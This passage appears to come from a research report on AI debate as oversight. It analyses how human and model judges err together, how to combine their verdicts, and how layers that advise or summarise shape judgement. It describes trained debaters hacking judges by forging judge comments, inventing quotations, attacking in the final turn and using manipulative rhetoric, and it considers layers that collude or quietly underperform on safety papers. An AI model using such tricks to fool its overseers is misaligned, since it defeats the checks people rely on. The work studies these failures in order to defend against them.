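No experiment seems to have tested whether a dishonest debater can mislead a human judge by influencing the judge's adviser. Neither Jain and colleagues nor Recchia and colleagues included an adversary. The evidence-only result therefore shows that people use quotations better than verdicts when the adviser makes honest mistakes, but not that they would still do so if a debater influenced which quotations they saw.

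### Judging before seeing the advice

One possible defence is to have judges record a verdict before they see any advice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. It is not enough by itself. In the studies by Recchia and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues, all participants answered first, and many still adopted wrong answers. Neither study had a group that skipped this step, so the results cannot show how much it helped.

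Recording a first verdict also lets the company see when advice changed a judge's mind. The company could then send those debates to a second judge who has not seen the advice. If the second judges usually agree with the first verdict, the advice may be doing harm. But judges have to read the debate before the advice can save them any time.

### Showing the case for both sides

An adviser could present the best case for each answer without choosing between them. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people who saw arguments for both answers moved less towards the model's answer. They were also more accurate when that answer was wrong, although this comparison was unplanned.

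The fact-checking study included a similar condition, in which raters saw one explanation arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not. Raters showed no sign of over-reliance, but their overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below the 67.3% of unassisted raters. They had twice as much text to read as in any other condition and may have ignored much of it. Nobody had trained the model to argue for both sides, so a better version might help.

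Two opposing cases would partly repeat the transcript for a debate judge. They would be most useful when the judge has only a summary, but the critic would still need a way to correct a weak version of its argument.

### Telling judges where the adviser fails

In three studies, people still followed bad advice after being given general warnings. Jain and colleagues warned raters repeatedly, Jones and colleagues told students that the adviser might be wrong, and Recchia and colleagues told participants that the model was not always correct. A more specific warning, such as that the adviser often misses unfair comparisons, might work better, but none of these studies tested one.

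Feedback on particular cases did change behaviour. The company could mix debates with known answers into each judge's work and reveal afterwards whether the adviser had been right. If these test debates were all ordinary cases that the adviser handles well, judges would learn to trust it, like the students who adopted a false answer 67% of the time after four rounds of good advice. The test set should therefore include recent debates in which a dishonest debater misled the adviser, so judges learn what those failures look like.

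## Errors that humans and models share, and training that finds them

A human judge can correct a model's mistake only if the human doesn't make the same mistake. The attacks described so far mostly changed what the human saw. A debater could also let the human see the whole debate and win with an argument that fools both judges. How often that works depends on each judge's error rate and on how much their errors overlap.

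### How often both judges are wrong

Suppose the company's human judges are wrong in 20% of debates and the model layer in 10%. If the errors are independent, both are wrong in 20% × 10% = 2% of debates. With *h* for the human's error rate, *m* for the model's and ρ for the correlation between their errors, the general formula is:

*share of debates in which both are wrong = hm + ρ√(h(1 − h) × m(1 − m))*

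If one judge is wrong in 10% of debates and the other in 20%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 2% of debates. A correlation of 0.5 between their errors adds 6 percentage points, raising that to 8%.

| Correlation between errors | Both judges wrong | Model mistakes the human gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 20% |
| 0.67 | 10% | 0% |

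The correlation can't go above 0.67 here, because at that point the human is wrong in every debate the model gets wrong. Testing each judge separately would not reveal the correlation, since in every row the human is right 80% of the time and the model 90%.

People and models may share few errors when nobody is trying to mislead them. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, unassisted raters were wrong on 38.5% of the low-confidence sentences that the model got wrong and on 28.7% of those it got right, which implies a correlation of about 0.1 between human and model errors. These figures cover only sentences the model was unsure about, so the correlation could be different for its confident mistakes.

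Models share more errors with each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had model judges choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with reference labels. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21. For *n* judges with average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), so these ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

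The overlap was larger among stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Wrong reference labels might account for some of this, because accurate judges would all be marked wrong where a label is wrong. Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause.

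A second leading model may therefore be a weaker check on the layer than its accuracy suggests. A human could be a more independent check, but no published study seems to have measured how far human and model errors overlap in debates written to mislead.

### How training raises the overlap

Training can increase the number of shared errors without changing either judge. Suppose one debate in ten contains a wrong argument that sounds plausible. In those debates, the human errs 65% of the time and the model 55%. In the other debates, the human errs 15% of the time and the model 5%. Within each group, the two judges err independently.

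The averages are still 20% and 10%, but both judges are now wrong in 4.3% of debates instead of 2%, because the plausible arguments give both of them trouble. A debater who wins more often with such arguments will learn to use them more:

| Debates with a plausible wrong argument | Human wrong | Model wrong | Both wrong | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 10% | 4.3% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 40% | 30% | 18.3% | 0.28 |
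| 100% | 65% | 55% | 35.8% | 0 |

In the last row, both judges are wrong more than a third of the time, yet the correlation is zero. Every debate in that row is equally hard, so one judge's error no longer helps predict the other's. A company that monitored only the correlation would think the problem had gone away, so it should also track how often both judges are wrong, using recent debates with known answers.

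*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how this can happen with model judges. A small Qwen model answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without a reference solution. Training then rewarded the answers it had accepted. The acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

The wrong answers also became more convincing to judges not used in the training. A Llama model accepted 48% of the wrong answers before training and 57% afterwards, and a Gemma model's rate rose from 76% to 92%. A panel that required the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to agree accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. Using the panel's verdict as the training reward did not solve the problem.

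Zhou argues that this happens because all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If training makes wrong answers look more plausible, every judge becomes more likely to accept them, and so does a panel that counts their votes. However, the experiment was a severe test because Zhou stopped the model from writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers to exploit. When the model could reason, the gap between acceptance and accuracy fell from 74 points to between 9 and 13. The judges were also small models, and no human or opposing debater was involved.

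Some learned tricks work only on the judge that rewarded them. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that wrong answers found by training against two judge models partly fooled a third from another family, while those found against a smaller judge hardly fooled it. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) distinguishes tricks tied to one answer, which don't work outside the training set, from tricks tied to a form of answer, which carry over to new questions. For example, in its next debate a debater can reuse a reassuring way of explaining any unfair comparison, but not a false claim about one old method's settings.

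Adding a human judge to the reward removes many of the tricks that fool only the model. Suppose one trick fools the model in 60% of debates and people in 5%, while a second fools each of them in 30% and both at once in 20%. Training favours the first trick if the model alone decides the reward. If the debater has to convince both judges, the first trick works in at most 5% of debates, so training favours the second.

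The human check is still useful because it cuts the debater's best success rate from 60% to 20%. But training now rewards the debater for learning to exploit errors that people and models share, so the old measurement will understate how much their errors overlap.

A judge can avoid accepting wrong answers by working out its own answer before assessing the debater's. When Zhou made the judge commit to an answer first, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers instead of 71.9%. A wrong answer can then pass only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. However, *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) found that this method made the results worse on a task the judge could not solve.

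That restricts its use in debate, which is meant for questions the judge cannot answer alone. In the debate about the badly tuned baseline, the layer could recalculate the speed-up from the paper's table before reading the defender's account, but it could not work out how fast the old method would have been with better settings unless someone reran the experiment.

### Arguments that move people and models

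The closest evidence of weaknesses shared by human and model judges comes from the detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues. One debater accused the true culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. A model then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals in one of four ways: it used early information to anchor the judge's view, added logical fallacies, added professional-sounding jargon or lengthened the text. The researchers applied each manipulation equally often to the right and wrong sides, so they could separate its effect from the effect of being right.

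Six models from different families judged the manipulated debates before any participants saw them. The researchers kept a manipulation if it moved at least one model's verdict towards the manipulated side and moved none away. Otherwise they generated another version. The final set had 64 manipulated debates and 4 unmanipulated ones, and 369 people each judged one debate.

The manipulations shifted human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Moving a manipulation from one side to the other would therefore change the result by about 17 points. The estimates for the four kinds ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant on its own. The study supports the claim that such manipulation works overall, but not that jargon or length in particular works.

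The manipulations had already worked on a model, so their effect on people suggests that people and models share some weaknesses. It does not show how often an attack that fools a model will also fool a person. Measuring that would have required showing people the rejected versions too. If those had also moved people by 8.6 points, success on the model would not have helped predict which manipulations work on people. If they had moved nobody, the overlap would have been large.

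A manipulation passed the screening if it succeeded with at least one of the six models, so the evidence for a shared weakness is even weaker. The plan also assigned only about five human judges to each manipulated debate, too few to tell which individual manipulations worked.

Even so, a dishonest debater could screen arguments in a similar way. Trying arguments on a model is much easier than trying them on people, so even a modest overlap in their errors would make the model useful for practice. However, Liu and colleagues told their models which kinds of manipulation to use and did not test whether debaters would learn them through training.

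The opponent was also weaker than a real one. The researchers rewrote one side's turns but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never answered the new wording. A live opponent could point out a fallacy or explain jargon, which might reduce the effect. But a trained debater would have far more chances to find an argument that works.

Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, while everyone else chose it 63% of the time. Recognising the manipulation may have protected them, but they answered that question after giving their verdict, so some may have described the side they had just voted against as biased.

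Speaking order was associated with a larger difference in accuracy than the manipulations were. People were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so differences between the stories could explain some of this gap. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that model judges are also known to be sensitive to order. The company could have both debaters write each turn simultaneously, as Carro and colleagues did, and vary whose turn the judge reads first.

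Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. A layer that draws attention to such evidence might help, although these participants may have been better judges anyway. AI-assisted peer review is also vulnerable to presentation. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) raised AI reviewers' scores by having a model rewrite the papers without improving the science.

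### Juries with the same blind spot

The company could give each important debate to several judges. Voudouris proposes human juries as a partial remedy for judge hacking, but warns that they help only when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated. If the jurors share a bias, combining their verdicts can make the error more likely.

Suppose each of seven jurors is wrong in 30% of ordinary debates and in 70% of debates that exploit a bias they share, and that their errors are independent within each kind of debate. The majority would be wrong in about 13% of the ordinary debates and 87% of the biased ones. The jury would do very well in a test made up of ordinary debates, but a debater who had learned to exploit the bias would win more often against the jury than against a single juror.

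Voudouris, Witte and Akata develop the warning in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the three argue that diverse juries might reduce the danger, but that if most jurors share a bias, the jury will preserve the resulting error.

Carro and colleagues found that debate improved the accuracy of human judges, but of the eight models that judged without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that decline could have been due to chance. The comparison favours people in one respect, because they had more room to improve. They started at 41.3%, while most of the models already knew many of the answers.

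The researchers also assembled panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and told each copy to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. The majority held the false belief in half of the panels, so an overall accuracy near 50% was largely a result of the design. The important question is whether debate and extra judges helped those panels overcome the majority's false belief.

Panels of judges that voted did not help much. Three-judge panels were right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% afterwards, which was not a significant difference. Expanding the panels to seven judges brought no significant improvement either. When most copies on a panel shared the false belief, majority voting preserved their error.

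Discussion among the judges helped only when the panels were diverse. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion in seven-judge panels that mixed several models and assigned personas. In panels of seven Claude copies, it changed from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could have been chance. The difference between the two changes was significant.

Conformity explains part of this result. In the uniform seven-judge panels, judges in the minority who had the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while those who had the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion moved more judges towards the truth. The mixed panels varied both the models and the personas, so the experiment cannot show which kind of diversity mattered.

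When people discussed a debate with each other afterwards, their accuracy barely changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. When people discussed debates with two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, the people's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant gain. The percentages imply a net improvement of only three people out of 105.

Those two models were each instructed to argue for one of the two answers, so they were not acting as independent jurors. The discussion was closer to a second debate than to advice from a model layer. It does not support the assumption that adding models to the jury will make people more accurate, but it does not rule out a benefit from models that judge freely.

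### Training against a fixed model judge

Kenton and colleagues tested what a model learns when it trains against a judge that never changes. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions. The researchers used the correct answers to measure progress, but not to reward the solver or its critic in the main debate experiments.

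Without an opponent, the solver learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It began inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's evaluations also became more superficial, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500.

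Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The solver's accuracy also stayed near its peak, which was probably more important because a company without an answer key would not know when to stop training before the solver began to get worse.

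The critic also exploited the judge by writing longer and longer texts, so Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them. These limits kept training stable, although at 150 words the critic sometimes still dominated, using bold text and emphatic language.

A word limit can hurt an honest debater, who may need more than 150 words to list the old method's settings, compare them with the new method's and explain why the difference matters. The limit prevents long, misleading attacks, but it could also cut out the one detail that shows the speed-up is false. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this problem and want future versions of debate that allow fuller explanations without letting the critic exploit the judge.

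Length limits also leave other tricks available. When the researchers weakened the judge by restricting its reasoning, the critic routinely invented quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Checking quotations automatically, as described for summaries, would catch the invented ones. Letting the solver reply kept the weakened judge more reliable, although the solver used some of its reply for emphatic attacks of its own.

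One version of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws, but its reward depended on convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. By late in training, the critic rarely conceded, whichever instructions it had received. The company should likewise expect that telling a debater to be fair will eventually make little difference if the reward depends only on winning.

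In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues argue that some dishonest criticism is acceptable because they use the critic to improve the solver's first answer, which is all they keep after training. This defence is weaker for the company, which uses the verdict itself to decide whether a paper contains untrue claims. A critic that persuades the judge to reject a sound paper has caused an error, even if it helped to train a better researcher.

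In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to propose and criticise solutions to mathematics problems, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The proposals became more accurate, but the judge increasingly rejected correct ones because the critic learned to make harsh, unfounded objections.

The critic spoke last. In the longer version of the debate, it learned to agree with the proposal at first and then attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge slowed this but did not prevent it. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising objections that the proposer can show to be unfounded, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. The plotted results come from one random seed, so the exact pattern may vary between runs.

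Both studies show that training can make a critic worse for the judge while improving the proposed answers, but they differ in how badly the judge deteriorated. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model used by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of its problems, so it had less to learn about mathematics. The word limits and the different judges may also have contributed to this difference, and no experiment has separated these causes.

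It is also unclear how much of debate's benefit comes from training an opponent. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* that extra rounds reduced judge hacking, but optimising the critic as well as the proposer added little. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, however, debates with a fixed critic did no better than training without an opponent.

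Gould and colleagues generated many responses and selected the best instead of training the model. Selection can find only behaviour the model already shows sometimes, whereas training can make such behaviour common and gradually build on it. Selection takes less compute, but it may miss the attacks that would emerge during a longer training run.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026) found that as agents in an image-classification game became better at exploiting a fixed judge, accuracy fell under consultancy but stayed level under debate. However, debate was barely more accurate than combining the same judge's answers over many random selections from the image. The opponent may have helped more by making the judge harder to exploit than by exposing particular lies. If so, the company could get some of the same protection by having the layer judge several random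 selections of turns, although each selection might omit the decisive turn.

All of these experiments used model judges, so they do not show which learned tricks would also fool people. A human reader would probably find it odd if a solution included comments written to look like the judge's. Length and confident language are more worrying, because people can also mistake them for substance. The company could have people read a random sample of winning debates at each stage of training to look for new tricks. These readers will be better at spotting tricks that fool only the layer than tricks that also fool people.

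Kenton and colleagues suspect that debaters trained hard against any fixed judge will eventually find its flaws unless something else prevents it. An opponent is one safeguard. Retraining the layer on recent failures could be another, but the debaters would then adapt to the new layer. The company would also have to retest how much the layer's errors overlap with human errors after each retraining, since correcting the mistakes that people notice can leave the shared ones in place.

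### Layers from the debaters' own family

The company may find it convenient to use another copy of the debaters' model as the layer. *PromptOps* lists self-preference, a tendency to favour text from the same model family, among the known biases of model judges. If both debaters come from the layer's family, this tendency does not clearly help either side. Shared blind spots are a greater concern, because the layer may also miss an error that the defender failed to notice when writing. A discussion of the critic experiments by Elasky and colleagues raises the same concern about a critic from the judge's family.

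Using models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found mixed results on whether models from the same family share more errors. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 among three Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a small open one gave a correlation of only 0.07.

A weaker layer could therefore be more independent, but it may also be easier to fool. In the tests by Kenton and colleagues, weakening the judge made the solver exploit it faster. The company would have to test candidate layers on its own recent debates, measuring how accurate each layer is and how often it fails on the same debates as the human judges.

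Collusion is a different problem from a shared mistake. Kenton and colleagues note that debate gives an accurate signal only if both AI systems try as hard as they can to win. Systems that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge. The team hopes to avoid this by starting debate training before the models intend to collude and by rewarding each debater for defeating the other.

A colluding layer would make the problem harder to detect. If the critic mentioned the badly tuned baseline only briefly and the layer left it out of the summary, each action could look like an ordinary mistake. A separate reward for the critic would not correct the layer. The company also could not rely on the layer's average accuracy, because the layer might work well except when cooperating with a debater. Random human audits of full transcripts would still cover some of these cases, but a critic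 that deliberately held back could leave little for the auditor to find.

A layer might also do worse work on some subjects and give no sign of it, even without colluding with anyone. For example, it might check claims less carefully when the disputed paper is about AI safety. If such papers made up a small share of the company's debates, the layer's overall accuracy would hardly change.

The company could test for this with matched debates that contain the same known errors but describe the research differently. If the layer flagged 80% of false claims in ordinary debates and 70% in debates about safety, the company would need roughly 300 false claims in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test would work only if the layer treated these debates as it treats real ones.

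## Whether two judges give a stronger guarantee than one

Whether a second judge makes cheating harder depends on the rule that combines the two judgments into one verdict. Some rules require a dishonest debater to fool both the human and the model, while others let it win by fooling just one.

### Which debates fool which judge

A debate fools a judge if the judge would rule for the dishonest debater. The result is a false acceptance if the disputed paper is flawed and the defender is dishonest, and a false rejection if the paper is sound and the critic is dishonest.

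Suppose the company holds 100 debates about flawed papers and 100 about sound ones. In each group, 20 debates fool the human and 10 fool the model. Both counts include the same 5 debates that fool both judges, so 15 fool only the human, 5 fool only the model and 75 fool neither.

| Rule | Flawed papers accepted | Sound papers rejected | No verdict, in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 20 | 20 | 0 |
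| Model alone | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Both must accept | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Disagreement means no verdict | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Routing to one judge | 5 to 25 | 5 to 25 | 0 |
| Human sees only the model's view | unknown | unknown | 0 |

With routing, the outcome depends on which judge gets which debate. A perfect router would avoid the fooled judge whenever it could, so only the 5 debates that fool both judges would get the wrong verdict. If the dishonest debater controlled the router, all 25 debates that fool at least one judge would get the wrong verdict. The last row is unknown because the counts are for a human who reads the whole debate.

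A small number of failures is not a worst-case guarantee. Cutting the number of debates that go wrong from 20 to 5 helps against an opponent that finds them by chance, but much less against one that has learned to produce debates like those 5.

### When both judges must accept

If the company uses a paper only when both judges accept it, a flawed paper gets through only if a single debate fools both. An honest critic who can always convince the human can therefore block any flawed paper, even if the defender easily fools the model.

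Two judges can provide a guarantee that neither provides alone. Suppose that comments forged to look like the judge's fool the model but look odd to a person, while dense jargon fools the person but not a model that looks up every term. The defender can beat either judge separately, but it cannot beat them together if no debate fools both. This is the best case for a second judge, and the guarantee fails once training finds a weakness that both judges share.

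The protection covers only flawed papers. When the paper is sound, a dishonest critic wins by fooling either judge, so false rejections rise from 20 to 25. The honest defender's task is also harder, because it must convince both judges with the same text. A person may need a short explanation, while the model may need a complete list of settings. Under a 150-word limit, the defender might have room for only one of these, and could then lose even if it could convince each judge separately.

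In early training runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic without a word limit led the model judge to reject almost every solution. Requiring human approval as well would not have saved any of the rejected solutions, because the model's rejection alone would have been enough to block them.

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues uses a similar rule for the final paper from the data centre. A "checker" version of the model debates the paper *n* times, and the company uses the paper only if every debate ends in the paper's favour. If each debate wrongly accepts a flawed paper 10% of the time and the errors are independent, three debates would all accept it 0.1% of the time. But if 10% of flawed papers contain an error that fools the judge every time, three debates still accept 10% of flawed papers. Repetition also leads the company to reject more sound papers. If each debate independently rejects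 a sound paper 10% of the time, the company rejects 27% of sound papers after three debates.

### When disagreement means no verdict

The company could instead accept or reject a paper only when the judges agree. A wrong verdict then requires fooling both judges, whichever debater is dishonest. But fooling just one still blocks a decision, which happens in 20 of the 100 debates in each group.

A dishonest debater can win by preventing a verdict. If the company shelves every paper without a verdict, a critic who wants to stop sound research needs to fool only one of the two judges. The same is true of someone defending a flawed paper if the company uses papers that have no verdict. If the company instead asks another person to decide, the debater gets another chance to persuade someone.

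Training has to assign a reward to these debates too. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a debate without a verdict ½ to each side. Over 100 debates, the dishonest debater earns 5 for the debates that fool both judges and 10 for the 20 that fool one. The total of 15 is exactly halfway between the 20 it would earn before the human alone and the 10 it would earn before the model alone. With *h* and *m* for the two judges' error rates and *b* for the share of debates that fool both, the average reward is:

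*b + ½(h + m − 2b) = (h + m)/2*

The overlap *b* cancels out, so judges who make different mistakes reduce the number of wrong verdicts but not the reward for cheating. Averaging the judges' votes has the same effect. Kenton and colleagues sampled their model judge eight times and rewarded each debater in proportion to its share of the votes. If a company averaged a human vote and a model vote in this way, a debater that reliably fooled one of them would get half the reward every time.

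Paying neither side when the judges disagree would cut the dishonest debater's earnings to 5, but it would also punish the honest debater for a judge's mistake. The game would also no longer be zero-sum, and Kovařík and Carey warn that this gives debaters a reason to collaborate. Both could gain by getting the judges to agree, even on the wrong answer.

Abstaining can still be worthwhile on average. When Carro and colleagues pooled people's verdicts from two of their debate experiments, 61.3% were right. A company that acted only on verdicts given with at least 85% confidence would have been right 75% of the time, but would have left 72.4% of the cases undecided.

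### When only one judge decides

Routing each debate to one judge gives up the main advantage of having two, because a dishonest debater needs to fool only the judge who gets the case. A guarantee requires that the honest side can win any debate before whichever judge the router might send it to.

Choosing the judge at random after the debate ends would help a little, because the debater wouldn't know which judge to aim its argument at. But a trick that fools only one judge would still work half the time. In the example, an even split between the judges would produce 15 wrong verdicts per 100, more than the model produces alone. Random selection protects the company from a manipulated router, but it doesn't force the debater to fool both judges.

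### When the human sees only the model's view

A view can make the human easier or harder to fool. A summary that drops turn 23 lets the defender fool a human who would have noticed the badly tuned baseline. One that removes jargon and puts the running times next to each other could protect a human who would have been confused by the full debate. Neither testing the human on full transcripts nor testing the layer alone shows which effect is larger.

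Even a layer that adds mostly accurate information can make verdicts worse. In a small experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions about three fictional continents three times. The debaters could read a description of the continent that the judge could not see. After the debate, the judge could ask another model whether the description supported particular claims, and that model answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

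| Questions the judge could ask | Dishonest wins, 70B judge | Dishonest wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | not tested |

The larger judge was fooled more than four times as often with one question as with none. The extra information turned right verdicts into wrong ones for two main reasons. In about 60% of these cases for the larger judge, it checked a claim by the honest debater that was true or nearly true, and received the answer "no". For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not mention a dispute, so the right answer was "not addressed".

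The smaller judge made a different mistake in about 80% of its cases. It checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, got a "yes" and concluded that the dishonest side had the better argument.

This is used to argue that a few checks can be worse than none, because the judge gives too much weight to whatever it happened to check. People may well do the same. A human judge who sees a tick beside the defender's running times may trust the speed-up more, even though nobody disputed the running times.

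The experiment is limited. The models were old and fairly weak, each question appeared three times, and the smaller judge's differences could partly be due to chance. The perfect score with 20 questions comes from only 39 debates. If the true failure rate were still 5.3%, as with five questions, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing no failures in 39 debates.

The first cause also seems avoidable. The debaters never saw the judge's questions or the answers, so the honest debater could not explain that "without dispute" was a side issue. The company could let both debaters reply briefly to the layer's checks before the human decides.

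### Keeping the two judgements separate

Requiring both judges to agree protects against wrong verdicts only if the human's judgement is separate from the model's. The human therefore needs to read the original debate without seeing the model's verdict, flags or summary.

In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, raters were more likely to share the model's mistakes when they saw its reasoning and verdict. Of the model's 111 mistakes on low-confidence sentences, unassisted raters shared about 43 and assisted raters about 61. If raters always followed the model, they would share all 111, and requiring the two to agree would be no better than using the model alone.

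A summary can have the same effect without containing a verdict. If the layer misses the point about the baseline, it may accept the paper and leave turn 23 out of the summary it writes for the human. If the human then accepts the paper too, the company will record two acceptances, although the defender needed only one successful attack. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a page of open research problems, describes a general danger in oversight that several pieces of evidence can look independent but come from the same source, which makes the judge overconfident. The page adds that human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time, so separating the judgements will not remove errors that both judges would have made anyway.

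Discussion between the judges before they vote carries a similar risk. When Carro and colleagues required panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 copies to reach a consensus, accuracy was 44.0%, compared with 53.8% when the copies voted independently. In panels where most copies started with the true belief, discussion to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 81.9%. Human groups that voted independently improved from 43.1% accuracy before the debate to 62.5% after it, or 65.3% when more confident votes counted for more. These are averages, but they suggest that the company should collect both verdicts before either judge sees the other's.

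If both judges must accept, the company can save time by showing people only the papers that the model has already accepted, but this breaks the separation. People will soon realise that every paper they see has passed, and this will influence them as the model's advice would. Mixing in some papers that the model rejected would hide its verdict again and would also reveal some of its false rejections.

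The company's judges have time for only a few hundred of the several thousand debates each week, so they can't judge every debate separately. The company could reserve separate human judgement for a random sample and for the most important decisions, such as whether to use a finished paper.

### A human who is wrong on a few questions

The discussion so far has treated each judge as either fooled or not. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, by Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, uses a more precise model of human error. It starts from an enormous computation that follows every possible branch of an argument and asks a human to settle the question at the end of each. Running it in full would give a safe answer but take far too much computation, so debate skips most of the steps.

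The human in this model is an "oracle", a source that takes a question and returns an answer, which may differ each time. Repeated queries average out only random errors, so Irving assumes that the human is systematically wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. This assumption doesn't require anyone to know which questions those are.

The proposed protocol gives the critic, Bob, a power called "Bob rejection". Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions from μ. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the human, Bob can replace the answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any such fraction of the questions.

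Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark ten. If Alice's false claim depends on the human's systematic errors, an honest Bob who knows where those errors are can mark the affected questions and supply the right answers, and Alice loses.

A dishonest Bob can use the same power against a true claim. If Alice's argument rests on a single answer, he can mark that question and overwrite its answer, so she needs an argument supported by many answers. Suppose she wins if most of the answers support her. The human might be wrong on ten questions, and Bob can overwrite the answers to ten others, so she needs at least 41 separate questions to be sure of a majority.

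The burden of proof therefore matters in the company's debate. If the defender has to prove that the paper is sound, the honest critic can reject answers, and the flawed paper should fail. If the critic has to prove that nobody tuned the baseline, its case may rest on one or two answers that the defender can overwrite.

To also stop Bob from changing his rule to suit each question, Irving borrows from cross-examination. A frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, decides whether to reject each question and is reset every time. Testing Cliff on random questions from μ shows whether he rejects too many. But Cliff must have worked out in advance how to treat every question that might arise, which Irving acknowledges could be very hard.

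In a comment on the post, Wei Dai raised two objections. First, many questions have no known answers to compare with the human's, so it is unclear how anyone could measure ε. Second, the questions relevant to one dispute may be a tiny fraction of all questions. Bob could then overwrite every answer that matters and stay within his limit. For example, questions about one old method's settings would make up less than 1% of all the questions people might answer about AI research.

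Irving replied to the first objection with two suggestions. Where more time and expertise give better answers, researchers can use those answers to estimate the ordinary judges' error rate. Otherwise, they can raise ε until the protocol stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. The second method finds how much protection is possible while the protocol still makes useful progress, which may be less than the company needs.

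Newer theory relies on similar conditions. *How to Avoid Debate (2026)* presents methods for checking a single AI system without an opponent, and one of them works when a small fraction of wrong answers from the human or database it consults would not change the final answer. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, designed a debate protocol for problems that break down into sufficiently stable subproblems. They proved that no other protocol for this class of problems can do better if it uses human judgement only by asking for answers. Doing better would require a different kind of problem or more knowledge of how human judgement works.

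### Adding a layer to the error bound

The post covers errors in the human's answers but not a layer that changes what the human sees. A simple derivation, which is not a published result, extends it to that case. Suppose the layer gives a misleading view on at most 1% of questions, and the human would be wrong on at most 2% of questions even with an accurate view. Then the human's answers are wrong on at most 3% of questions. This bound holds however the two kinds of error overlap, because every wrong answer involves at least one of them.

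If the two judges worked separately and both had to be fooled, the limit would be 1%, the smaller of the two rates. If their errors were also independent, it would be 0.02%. Placing the layer between the debate and the human adds its errors to the human's, while using it as a separate judge can cancel some of them.

All these limits apply to the distribution on which somebody measured them. A limit measured on the natural distribution may not hold on the induced one. If training makes no question more than *k* times as common, then:

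*error rate on the induced distribution ≤ k × error rate on the natural distribution*

If debaters make some questions 50 times as common, the 3% limit becomes 150%, so the pipeline could be wrong on every question that reaches the human. The 1% limit for separate judges becomes 50%, and the 0.02% limit for independent errors becomes 1%. To keep the induced error rate below 10%, the natural rate would have to be below 0.2%.

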